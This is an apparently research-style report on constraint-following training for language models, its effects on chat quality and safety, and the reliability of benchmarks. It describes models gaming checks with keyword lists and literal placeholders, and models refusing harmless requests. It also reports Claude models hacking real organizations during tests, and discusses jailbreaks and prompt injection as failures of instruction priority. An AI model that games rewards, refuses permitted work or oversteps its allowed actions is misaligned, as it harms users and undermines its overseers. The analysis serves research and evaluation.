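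Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a reward model. If *V* is the reward from the checking programs and *S* is the reward model's score, the combined reward *F* is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With one constraint worth 1 point, an answer that meets the constraint gets 2 if it scores above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. An answer that fails the constraint gets 0, however good it is.

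GRPO can make the keyword list less likely even though the list's reward of 0.5 is more than a failing answer gets. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer becomes more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here is the calculation for an invented group of four answers.

| Answer | Checks only: reward | Checks only: relative to group | Combined: reward | Combined: relative to group |
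|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, passes | 1 | +1.00 | 2 | +1.68 |
| Keyword list, passes | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Good, fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Poor, fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.76 |

When the reward comes only from the checks, training reinforces the keyword list as strongly as the good answer. The combined reward puts the list slightly below average, so training makes it less likely. This works only because the group contains a good answer that passes. If that answer had also failed, the keyword list would have had the highest reward in the group, and training would still have reinforced it. The combined reward therefore helps least with hard constraints, where good answers rarely pass.

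The balance also changes with the number of constraints. If a prompt has five constraints worth 1 point each, a poor answer that meets them all earns 4.5 points, while a good answer that misses one earns 5. With a single constraint, the poor answer that meets it earns more than the good answer that misses it.

The combined reward removed most of the harm and also much of the benefit.

| Benchmark | Before | Checks only | Combined reward | Share of the checks-only change that remains |
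|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 (+11.1) | 86.1 (+5.0) | 45% of the gain |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 (+19.1) | 30 (+4.5) | 24% of the gain |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 (−12.2) | 31.6 (−1.9) | 16% of the loss |

The remaining loss on AlpacaEval is small enough to be noise, because a win rate near 33% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. The remaining gain on IFBench, which has only 300 prompts, could also be partly noise.

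The reward is probably not the only cause of the difference between the last two runs. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps with eight answers per prompt, while Pyatkin and colleagues describe a typical run as 2,000 steps with 16 answers. Such choices can have a large effect on scores. In another of their experiments, the same Tülu model, trained on checks alone with a different set of prompts, reached 89.7 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench.

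### NVIDIA's version

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the same problem in NVIDIA's own models. In early experiments, rewarding the models only for passing constraint checks lowered their Arena-Hard scores. Training with a reward model beforehand had raised Arena-Hard by 18 to 20 points but lowered IFEval by 12 to 21.

For models that always reason before answering, they also combined the two kinds of reward:

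$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{S}) & \text{if the answer passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *Ŝ* is the reward model's score relative to the other answers in the group, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that passes earns 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above the group's average and 1.27 if it is one below. This is gentler than Pyatkin and colleagues' version, because a poor answer that passes always earns more than half as much as a good one. If half the group fails, training will still make the poor answer more likely. But if every answer passes, only quality determines which answers become more likely.

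For a model that can switch its reasoning on and off, the researchers found a simpler method. They trained it with the reward model in both modes, then did the constraint training with reasoning off. The improvement carried over to reasoning mode, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.3 on IFEval. They suspect that the model is less likely to discover shortcuts when it can't reason about the task first. Reversing the order of the two stages gave much worse results.

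### Protecting quality without a second model

A reward model takes extra memory and computing time, and its scores can be wrong. The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning uses less of both. It is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Yoon and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on Qwen3 1.7B. With a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality, the constraint score rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

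They developed an alternative called CALIF, which uses the original model to estimate whether an answer still suits the request. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text. CALIF takes the request without its constraints and calculates the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer *y*, and each *p* is the probability the original model assigns to one token given the request and the preceding tokens. A list of keywords is a very unlikely reply to a question about flower prices, so its ℓ is low.

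Simply rewarding a high ℓ backfired. Text that repeats itself is easy to predict, and the model learned to produce long, repetitive answers. CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit for each prompt. The lower limit, ℓ₀, comes from the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit, ℓ₁, comes from its answer to the request alone. If *v* is the share of constraints that the answer meets, the reward is

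$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Even a bonus of 0.1 can determine which answers the training promotes, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. When all the answers meet every constraint and none exceeds the upper limit, their rewards differ only by the bonus.

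The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B. The last column converts ℓ into a typical probability per token.

| Reward | IFBench score | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 | 22% |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 | 0.3% |
| Checks and a high ℓ | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 | 51% |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 | 24% |

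Across all five setups, CALIF raised the average IFBench score by 7.7 points, or 43% of the gain from checks alone, while quality stayed near its original level. The other training settings were the same, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between Pyatkin and colleagues' two runs. The result suggests that more than half of the improvement from checks-only training depended on sacrificing content.

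Replacing CALIF with an LLM judge led to a similar tradeoff. With Tülu 3 8B, CALIF scored 29.8% on IFBench and 5.23 on quality, while a reward that included a larger model's judgment scored 26.9% and 5.43. The judge-based reward had an advantage on quality because it used the same scoring instructions as the final test.

### Studies in which both scores rose

Three studies from 2025 report that a model got better at following constraints while its chat ability stayed the same or improved. In all three, training also rewarded the model for something besides passing the programmatic checks.

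*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns each request into a list of yes-or-no questions. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. An LLM judge scores the answer on every question, and a program also checks the questions that code can verify. The researchers used the scores to choose better and worse answers for DPO. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added a question to every list about whether the response directly addresses the request.

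In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues added an LLM check of whether the answer does what the user wanted. An answer gets 1 if it passes this check and all the others, and 0 otherwise, so a mere list of keywords gets 0.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, used programs to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check constraints on style and content. The reward was the average of the two verdicts. About 78% of the constraints in their training data needed a model's judgment.

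| Starting model | Added to the program checks | IFEval (strict) | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | checklist | 72.5 → 72.6 | Arena-Hard 51.3 → 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | check of intent | 72.6 → 83.7 | MT-Bench 8.39 → 8.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | check of intent | 73.9 → 80.2 | MT-Bench 8.12 → 8.30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | check of intent | 79.5 → 87.4 | MT-Bench 8.46 → 8.57 |
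| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | verdict on style and content | 68.4 → 84.5 | AlpacaEval 7.9 → 22.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | verdict on style and content | 59.9 → 75.6 | AlpacaEval 16.6 → 15.5 |

The changes on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, are tiny, so it's safer to say that IFDecorator preserved chat quality than that it improved it. Since IFDecorator also raised IFEval scores by 6 to 11 points, this is still a much better outcome than in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment.

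By contrast, the checklist method clearly improved chat scores, including a rise from 42.8 to 48.4 on Arena-Hard with style control, but it hardly changed strict IFEval accuracy. Accuracy under loose scoring rose from 75.0 to 77.3. The programs probably weren't responsible for the better chat scores, because a Qwen base model trained without them scored 23.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.4 when they were included.

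The largest improvement in the table, from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval, is due in large part to a weak starting model. Peng and colleagues began with Tülu before its preference training (DPO), when it was still poor at chat, so almost any training that rewarded sensible answers could have helped. The finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in their tests. Pyatkin and colleagues began with Tülu after DPO, and their model ended at 21.3. The two studies' AlpacaEval scores aren't directly comparable, but both trained models scored well below the finished Tülu 3. One study recorded a gain and the other a loss largely because they started from different versions of Tülu.

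R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's answers, had less room for such a gain. Its AlpacaEval score fell by about a point while its IFEval score rose by almost 16. So the added verdict on style and content may have prevented a serious loss here too, but Peng and colleagues didn't report how training on the checks alone would have affected the AlpacaEval score.

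IFDecorator compares training with and without a check that responses meet the intent of the instruction. Guo and colleagues wrote prompts designed to reveal when a model takes a shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, such as `<<title>>`, and a model takes the shortcut if it replies with the literal text `<<title>>`. With program checks alone, the model took shortcuts on up to 66% of these prompts during training. In the main comparison, the intent check reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. The model trained without that check had the highest IFEval score, 90.0%, but often took shortcuts.

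Guo and colleagues also had an LLM attempt each prompt several times, and kept only the prompts on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This filtering matters more when the reward is all or nothing, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns 0. Without the filter for prompts that were too hard, the IFEval score was 4.6 points lower. The filter may also discourage shortcuts, because each group is then more likely to contain an honest answer that passes.

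### Would users notice?

None of these studies measured which version users preferred. The AlpacaEval score, which fell from 33.5 to 21.3, is an LLM's estimate of quality.

LLM judges tend to favor long answers, and constraint training can make answers much shorter, so some of the measured loss in helpfulness could come from judge bias. The loss could still matter to users, since voters in the RSI Arena experiment also usually preferred the longer answer. Even a reader with no preference for long answers would reject "config" as an explanation of a piece of code.

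AlpacaEval could also make constraint training look worse than it is, because its scores depend little on the skill that improved. Someone who often needs an exact format might accept weaker prose if the model followed the format more reliably. ComplexBench's questions cover both format and usefulness, so Yoon and colleagues' results on it show what such a user would gain and lose.

| Model | Format, before → after checks-only training | Usefulness and factual accuracy, before → after |
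|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 51.4 → 55.4 | 58.9 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6 → 56.0 | 60.3 → 52.6 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 57.7 → 63.1 | 63.3 → 62.6 |

For most people, the first two models' trade of usefulness for format would be a bad one. The third model gained 5 points on format and lost less than 1 on usefulness, even though its reward also came from checks alone. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark with criteria written by experts, it satisfied every criterion on 44.6% of prompts, up from 41.1% before training. Users might well prefer the trained version of that model, but only a blind comparison on real requests could confirm this.

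## Are models with high constraint scores safer?

Models with high constraint scores are not reliably safer. A model that does everything a prompt asks will also obey a prompt that asks for something harmful. Suppose someone requests a recipe for a nerve agent in fewer than 200 words and without commas. A checking program would give full marks to a usable recipe that met both constraints, and also to the refusal "I can't help with that".

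A short refusal would fail a check that requires at least 400 words. A model trained only to pass such checks could therefore learn to refuse less often if its training data included harmful requests.

On the other hand, safe behavior often means following an instruction. For example, an operator (a company that builds a product on a model) may tell the model never to reveal customers' data, or a programmer may tell an AI agent not to delete any files. A model that loses track of a word limit may also lose track of these rules, so better instruction following could make it safer.

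The two arguments apply to different safety tests. The prompts in StrongREJECT and the adversarial half of FORTRESS are harmful requests, so a model that obeys them fails. A model also fails if it obeys the MASK prompts that tell it to mislead someone. But obeying the operator is the safe response in a test where a user tries to talk the model out of following an operator's rule. Neither argument has much bearing on BBQ, a test of social bias. Many of its questions give no basis for choosing between two people, and the model has to recognize this instead of relying on a stereotype.

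### Which safety tests rise with capability?

More capable models tend to get higher constraint scores. If they also did better on safety tests, constraint scores would predict safety even without a direct link between the two. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, investigated which safety test scores rise with capability.

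They first gave each of 26 open chat models a capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the rescaled results with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Model *i*'s capability score is

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j x_{ij}$$

where *x* is the model's rescaled result on benchmark *j* and *w* is that benchmark's weight. The method chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This single score captured 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks.

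Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, reversing the scores on some tests so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They also included Chatbot Arena and IFEval because developers often present human preference and instruction following as measures of alignment.

| Test | What a high result means | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
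| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | people prefer its answers | 0.62 |
| IFEval | meets verifiable constraints | 0.58 |
| RuLES, basic | follows the rules of a text scenario | 0.42 |
| RuLES, red team | follows them despite attempts to trick it | 0.16 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | doesn't comply with harmful requests | −0.18 |
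| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | doesn't comply when the prompt includes a known trick | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | doesn't guess from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 |

With 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance, so the results for RuLES red team, HarmBench and BBQ don't show a trend. The results at the top and bottom of the table are much clearer. More capable models scored higher on tests of knowledge about both ethics and weapons, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

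Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of a model's tendencies may not. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability. For example, scores on the bias benchmark BBQ have a correlation of 0.77 with capability when the question contains enough information to identify the right person, because the test then mostly measures reading comprehension. The correlation is −0.37 when that information is missing.

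RuLES provides the most relevant evidence on whether following instructions makes models safer. More capable models were somewhat better at following simple rules, but this advantage almost disappeared when a prompt reinterpreted a rule or disguised a request to break it. Safety depends on models following rules under those conditions, which IFEval doesn't test.

### A constraint score can point either way

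If capability were the only link between IFEval and a safety test, the correlation between the two would be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. These products are this report's own calculations from the figures above.

| Safety test | Expected correlation with IFEval |
|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.58 × 0.82 ≈ 0.48 |
| RuLES, red team | 0.58 × 0.16 ≈ 0.09 |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | 0.58 × −0.31 ≈ −0.18 |
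| Sycophancy | 0.58 × −0.67 ≈ −0.39 |
| WMDP | 0.58 × −0.89 ≈ −0.51 |

A developer could truthfully report that models with higher IFEval scores know more about ethics, but these models also know more about weapons, and capability alone could explain both patterns. IFEval and RuLES may also share an instruction-following skill that general capability doesn't explain, in which case their real correlation would be higher than 0.09.

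The 0.58 correlation between IFEval scores and capability is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. Among 27 base models, which had no assistant training, the correlation was only 0.17.

The models are also old, with Llama 3 and Mixtral among the strongest. Developers can change how often a model refuses requests without changing its capabilities, so the correlations for harmful requests may be quite different among current models. The result for weapons knowledge is more likely to still hold, though a model with dangerous knowledge can still refuse requests for it.

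### Safety after preference training

Comparing models trained from the same base removes much of the effect of capability. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B, Feuer and colleagues measured instruction following and also safety, which they scored as the average accuracy across existing safety benchmarks. This table shows the effect of adding DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | Change in instruction following | Safety, before → after DPO | Change in safety |
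|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +0.7 | 50.6 → 51.0 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +1.9 | 43.9 → 48.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | −2.0 | 47.9 → 48.5 | +0.6 |

The model with the largest gain in instruction following also had the largest gain in safety, but this is weak evidence of a link because none of the changes in instruction following is distinguishable from zero. The Magpie model's safety gain is clear, since the safety scores have margins of error of only 0.3 points. DPO can therefore improve safety without a detectable change in instruction following. However, the margins are small only because there were many test questions, and another training run might have given a different result.

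The scores before DPO are more consistent with a link between instruction following and safety. The Tülu model ranked first on both, the UltraChat model second and the Magpie model last. But with only three models, two unrelated measures would produce the same ranking one time in six.

If the agreement is real, the training data could explain it, because good data can improve both instruction following and safety without one improving the other. Feuer and colleagues found that larger fine-tuning datasets improved instruction following a lot and safety a little. Size can't be the whole explanation here, because the Magpie dataset was the largest of the three.

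### Ten assistants with no safety goal

RSI Arena provides a larger comparison. The instructions to its ten AI agents didn't mention safety, but Huang and colleagues ran four safety tests on the assistants the agents trained. StrongREJECT measures help with harmful requests and FORTRESS measures risk, so lower scores are safer on both. Higher scores are better on MASK and BBQ.

| Model, by the agent that trained it | IFBench | StrongREJECT ↓ | MASK ↑ | FORTRESS ↓ | BBQ ↑ |
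|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.7 | 1.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 93.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 67.1 | 34.8 | 93.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 26.0 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 17.9 | 71.4 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 25.0 | 2.6 | 63.0 | 43.0 | 82.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 62.3 | 55.3 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.3 | 12.2 | 71.6 | 32.4 | 74.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 23.3 | 1.2 | 72.2 | 23.1 | 84.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.7 | 1.0 | 67.7 | 18.9 | 91.9 |
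| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.7 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 53.2 | 77.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 21.3 | 31.4 | 60.3 | 36.2 | 86.8 |
| *NVIDIA's own version* | *33.3* | *1.0* | *61.6* | *48.5* | *83.0* |
| *Base model* | *15.0* | *16.9* | *83.6* | *9.6* | *17.0* |

The models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse gave more useful help with harmful requests than the base model did. They refused 54% to 64% of StrongREJECT's requests, about as often as the base model (61%), while NVIDIA's version refused 99%. The base model scored as safer than these three because, when it didn't refuse, its answers were seldom useful. Post-training made the three models more dangerous because it improved their answers without making them much more likely to refuse.

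The Astra agent's model scored highest of the ten on IFBench and gave almost no harmful help on StrongREJECT, yet it had the worst risk score on FORTRESS. Two tests of harmful requests can therefore give conflicting results for the same model.

This table gives the rank correlation between IFBench and each safety test, calculated for this report from Huang and colleagues' figures. The correlations are adjusted so that a positive number means models with higher IFBench scores were safer. The last column compares changes in the scores after the second round, in which each agent received its own model's conversations and votes.

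| Safety test | First round | Second round | Changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| MASK | 0.02 | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| FORTRESS | −0.17 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| BBQ | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Only one of these correlations, 0.68, is larger than chance would easily produce with ten models. Models whose IFBench scores rose tended to give less help with harmful requests, the opposite of what the neutrality argument might suggest. But in a table of twelve correlations, one this large could well occur by chance. Five of the ten models also had almost no room to improve on StrongREJECT, because they had scored 1.2 or less in the first round. On MASK, the correlation is almost as strong in the unfavorable direction, with honesty tending to fall as IFBench scores rose.

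Much of this comes from the MiniMax agent's model. While its IFBench score fell by a third, its StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5, so it became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Over the same period, its honesty score rose from 63.0 to 79.3, and voters grew to like it more. The votes may not have caused the increase in harmful help, because the agent trained the model on the model's own answers to public prompts rather than on the votes.

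The same model's score on the BBQ bias benchmark fell from 82.4 to 56.9, but the scoring program could not read a choice in 1,877 of its 5,000 answers. If those all counted as wrong, the model got about 91% of the readable answers right. Failing to follow a required format can lower a safety score even when a model's judgments are no worse, and this can create an artificial correlation between constraint scores and safety.

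The MiMo agent's model had a similar fall on BBQ, from 84.7 to 56.5, while its IFBench score rose slightly. This fall is more worrying because the model more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing. It got only 44.9% of these questions right.

### Refusing the right requests

A good StrongREJECT score can come from needless refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which developers steered a "teacher" model so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of AlpacaEval's harmless prompts. A second model learned from the teacher's refusals of harmful requests without learning to refuse harmless ones.

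Developers measure needless refusal with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of models, used 250 such questions from XSTest and 1,000 harder ones from OR-Bench. A safety result is much easier to interpret alongside one of these tests.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its general readiness to refuse. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones, its discriminability is

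$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Here are three invented models.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| More cautious | 97% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Better at telling them apart | 97% | 10% | 3.2 |

The second and third models do equally well on a test that contains only harmful requests, but only the third has become better at recognizing them. The second has just become more likely to refuse in general, which is a shift in response bias. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that changing the system prompt mostly shifts response bias. The prompts it covers range from "Respect the instruction hierarchy" to explicit rules about which instructions take priority. A model may therefore follow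 a safety instruction faithfully and still refuse many harmless requests.

Some evidence suggests that better instruction following can increase appropriate refusals. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes SpotLight, a method that makes a model give more attention to its instructions while it writes. SpotLight improved accuracy on ManyIFEval, a benchmark of verifiable constraints. It also improved refusals of harmful requests by an average of 4% on a general measure and 10% on a stricter one, while performance on harmless requests fell by about 2%. The average effects were modest, and Llama 8B had the largest gains. Another steering method, PASTA, also improved refusals but made some models refuse too often.

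Training a model on an unrelated skill can leave its refusals almost unchanged. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), a small Gemma 2 model refused 98.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on programming problems and 98.8% afterwards. Constraint training might have a larger effect because it rewards compliance directly. Researchers could check this by testing the same model on harmful and harmless requests before and after constraint training.

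Developers can also set separate targets for instruction following and refusals. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) trains a model to follow instructions while requiring it to refuse each unsafe prompt with high probability and each safe prompt with low probability. These extra requirements would be unnecessary if good instruction following guaranteed appropriate refusals.

### When instructions conflict

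Operators' rules protect people only if a model still follows them when a user asks it not to. Model developers therefore rank instructions by priority, in an order called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to respect this order, puts system instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and tool outputs, such as a web page the model has opened.

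The rule for combining instructions works step by step. Start with every possible answer and keep only those that satisfy the highest-priority instruction. Then go down the list. If some of the remaining answers also satisfy the next instruction, keep only those; if none do, ignore that instruction. In symbols, if *C* is the set of answers that satisfy instruction *k*, the set *F* of acceptable answers is

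$$F_k = \begin{cases} F_{k-1} \cap C_k & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ F_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an operator forbids a model to reveal a customer's address, and a user asks for the address in exactly ten words. The ideal response would be a ten-word refusal, which protects the address and still follows the length instruction. A program that checked only the length would give the same score to a ten-word answer that revealed the address.

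*IH-Benchmark* (2026) draws the same distinction, between whether a model satisfies an instruction and which instruction it follows when two conflict. Many attacks on language models can be understood as failures of priority. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to override its developer's rules, and in a prompt injection, text from an outside source overrides the instructions the model should follow. IFEval barely tests for these failures because it excludes illogical combinations of constraints.

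A model that follows instructions well can still choose the wrong one when two conflict. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests this by running each task twice, once with only the higher-priority instruction and once with a contradictory lower-priority instruction added. If one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% and another's from 90% to 40%, both follow instructions equally well when there is no conflict, but only the first can be trusted to keep to an operator's rule when there is one.

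*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, using formatting, vocabulary and style constraints that a program could check. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and others were unaffected by which message an instruction came from. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, putting an instruction in the system prompt had a larger effect on larger models.

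When the user and the system prompt conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. Its internal activity predicted which one it would follow, and adjusting that activity increased the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The demonstration covered only four conflicts, and it is still unknown whether the same mechanism governs conflicts over safety.

Verifiable constraints could still help train models to follow the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflict. Each task in *IH-Challenge* pairs a high-priority instruction with a program that can check compliance regardless of the other messages. A second model then writes lower-priority messages designed to make the first model break the rule. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) similarly rewrites half of its user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, so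 the model must work out how the two relate to earn its reward. In both cases, the reward depends on obeying the right instruction. A constraint score measured when other messages conflict with the constraint would be more relevant to safety than an IFEval score.

### When the instructions are wrong

Even perfect prioritization of instructions wouldn't be enough to make a model safe, because instructions can rest on false assumptions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

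In September, Anthropic published a follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed that case, and a broader search of 481 million found no others. The follow-up didn't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

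Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. The people running the tests share the blame, since they gave the models false information and had removed the usual safeguards against hacking. But a careful person in the models' position would stop at any sign that the targets were real, even if the task was unfinished. The prompts in IFEval and IFBench contain no reason to stop, and a model gets full marks for carrying out the instructions as written.

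## What does a high score certify?

A high constraint score certifies only that a model's answers passed certain checks on certain prompts. Most readers also want to know whether the model would do as well on similar prompts, on unfamiliar constraints, or on their own work, but each of those conclusions needs further evidence.

### How precise is the score?

IFEval's 541 prompts are a sample of all the prompts that someone could write with its 25 types of constraint. Another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

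$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 90% on IFEval has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and a score of 50% on IFBench's 300 prompts has a margin of about 5.7 points.

Suppose one model scores 90% on IFEval and another scores 92%. If we treat the two results as independent, the 2-point gap has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so it could easily be chance.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt can do better, because both answered the same prompts. Prompts that both models pass, or both fail, don't help show which is better. The 92% model passes 11 more prompts than the other (498 against 487), and the strength of that evidence depends on how many prompts only one model passes. Here are two invented cases.

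| Prompts that only one model passes | Passed by the 92% model | Passed by the 90% model | Chance of so large a gap if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 7 | 4% |
| 75 | 43 | 32 | 25% |

The 92% model is probably better in the first case, but the gap could well be luck in the second. Nobody can tell from the published scores which case applies, so a developer who wants to claim a 2-point lead has to compare the individual results.

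Asking every question several times also helps by averaging out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove the luck of which questions the benchmark contains. Artificial Analysis runs a 294-question version of IFBench five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The first and second models on its IFBench page are 0.4 points apart, which is about one question.

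### What happens when the prompt changes slightly?

The margin of error assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much small changes to prompts matter by writing nine variants of every IFEval prompt and running 46 models on them.

One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Each original prompt has nine variants. Three reword it, three add a harmless constraint, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line, and three change its details, for example by asking for around 450 words. A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants. The researchers also gave four models each original prompt ten times and counted how often all ten answers passed.

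| Model | Original prompt, once | Original and nine variants, all passed | Original prompt ten times, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 52.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | – |

Passing all ten prompts is hard even for a model that copes well with new wording, so these drops are less alarming than they look. If a model had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures tended to fall in the same groups of prompts.

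The last column gives a fairer baseline. Llama 3.3 lost 6.5 points when it had to pass the same prompt ten times, and another 14.6 when the prompts differed. Qwen3 8B lost 16.6 points with repetition and another 12.2 with the variants. The split is only approximate, because the repeated answers used a more random setting than the variants did.

Some variants are also harder than the originals, since "around 450 words" allows a narrower range of lengths than "at least 400". Rewording alone hurt performance less. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changed details and 86.5% for extra constraints.

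The overall score hides large differences between constraint types. The table shows averages for six strong models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3.

| Constraint | Average accuracy | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Include a title in double angle brackets | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Use no commas | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| Answer in JSON, a data format | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| Meet a word count | 89.7% | 63.3% |
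| Write only in capitals | 79.7% | 38.7% |

A company whose software needs valid JSON every time would learn little from a total score that also gives credit for including titles. Small differences can also matter within a single type of constraint. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B for answers of every length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, and found that changing a limit from 600 words to 610 could make many of its answers fail.

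Most commercial products also put their own system prompt before the user's request. In the same study, giving a model a persona in the system prompt reduced the share of fully passed groups by up to 8.2%, although the effect varied between models. Telling a model to follow instructions carefully didn't help.

### Errors in the checking programs

A faulty program can reject a good answer or accept a bad one. Dong and colleagues corrected several flaws in IFEval before they tested any models:

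- A prompt required at least four "#" symbols, but the program could count only the letters a to z.
- A prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the program required fewer than six.
- A prompt asked for exactly six asterisks and then showed seven as the example.
- A prompt told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to avoid commas.

Few of the prompts are reportedly flawed. Each prompt is worth only 0.18 points, so a handful of errors hardly changes a score of 60%. Errors matter more for a model that scores 95.9%, because it fails just 22 prompts. If five of those were impossible, flawed prompts would account for nearly a quarter of its failures. Small differences between scores also mean little when one developer used the original prompts and another used a corrected set.

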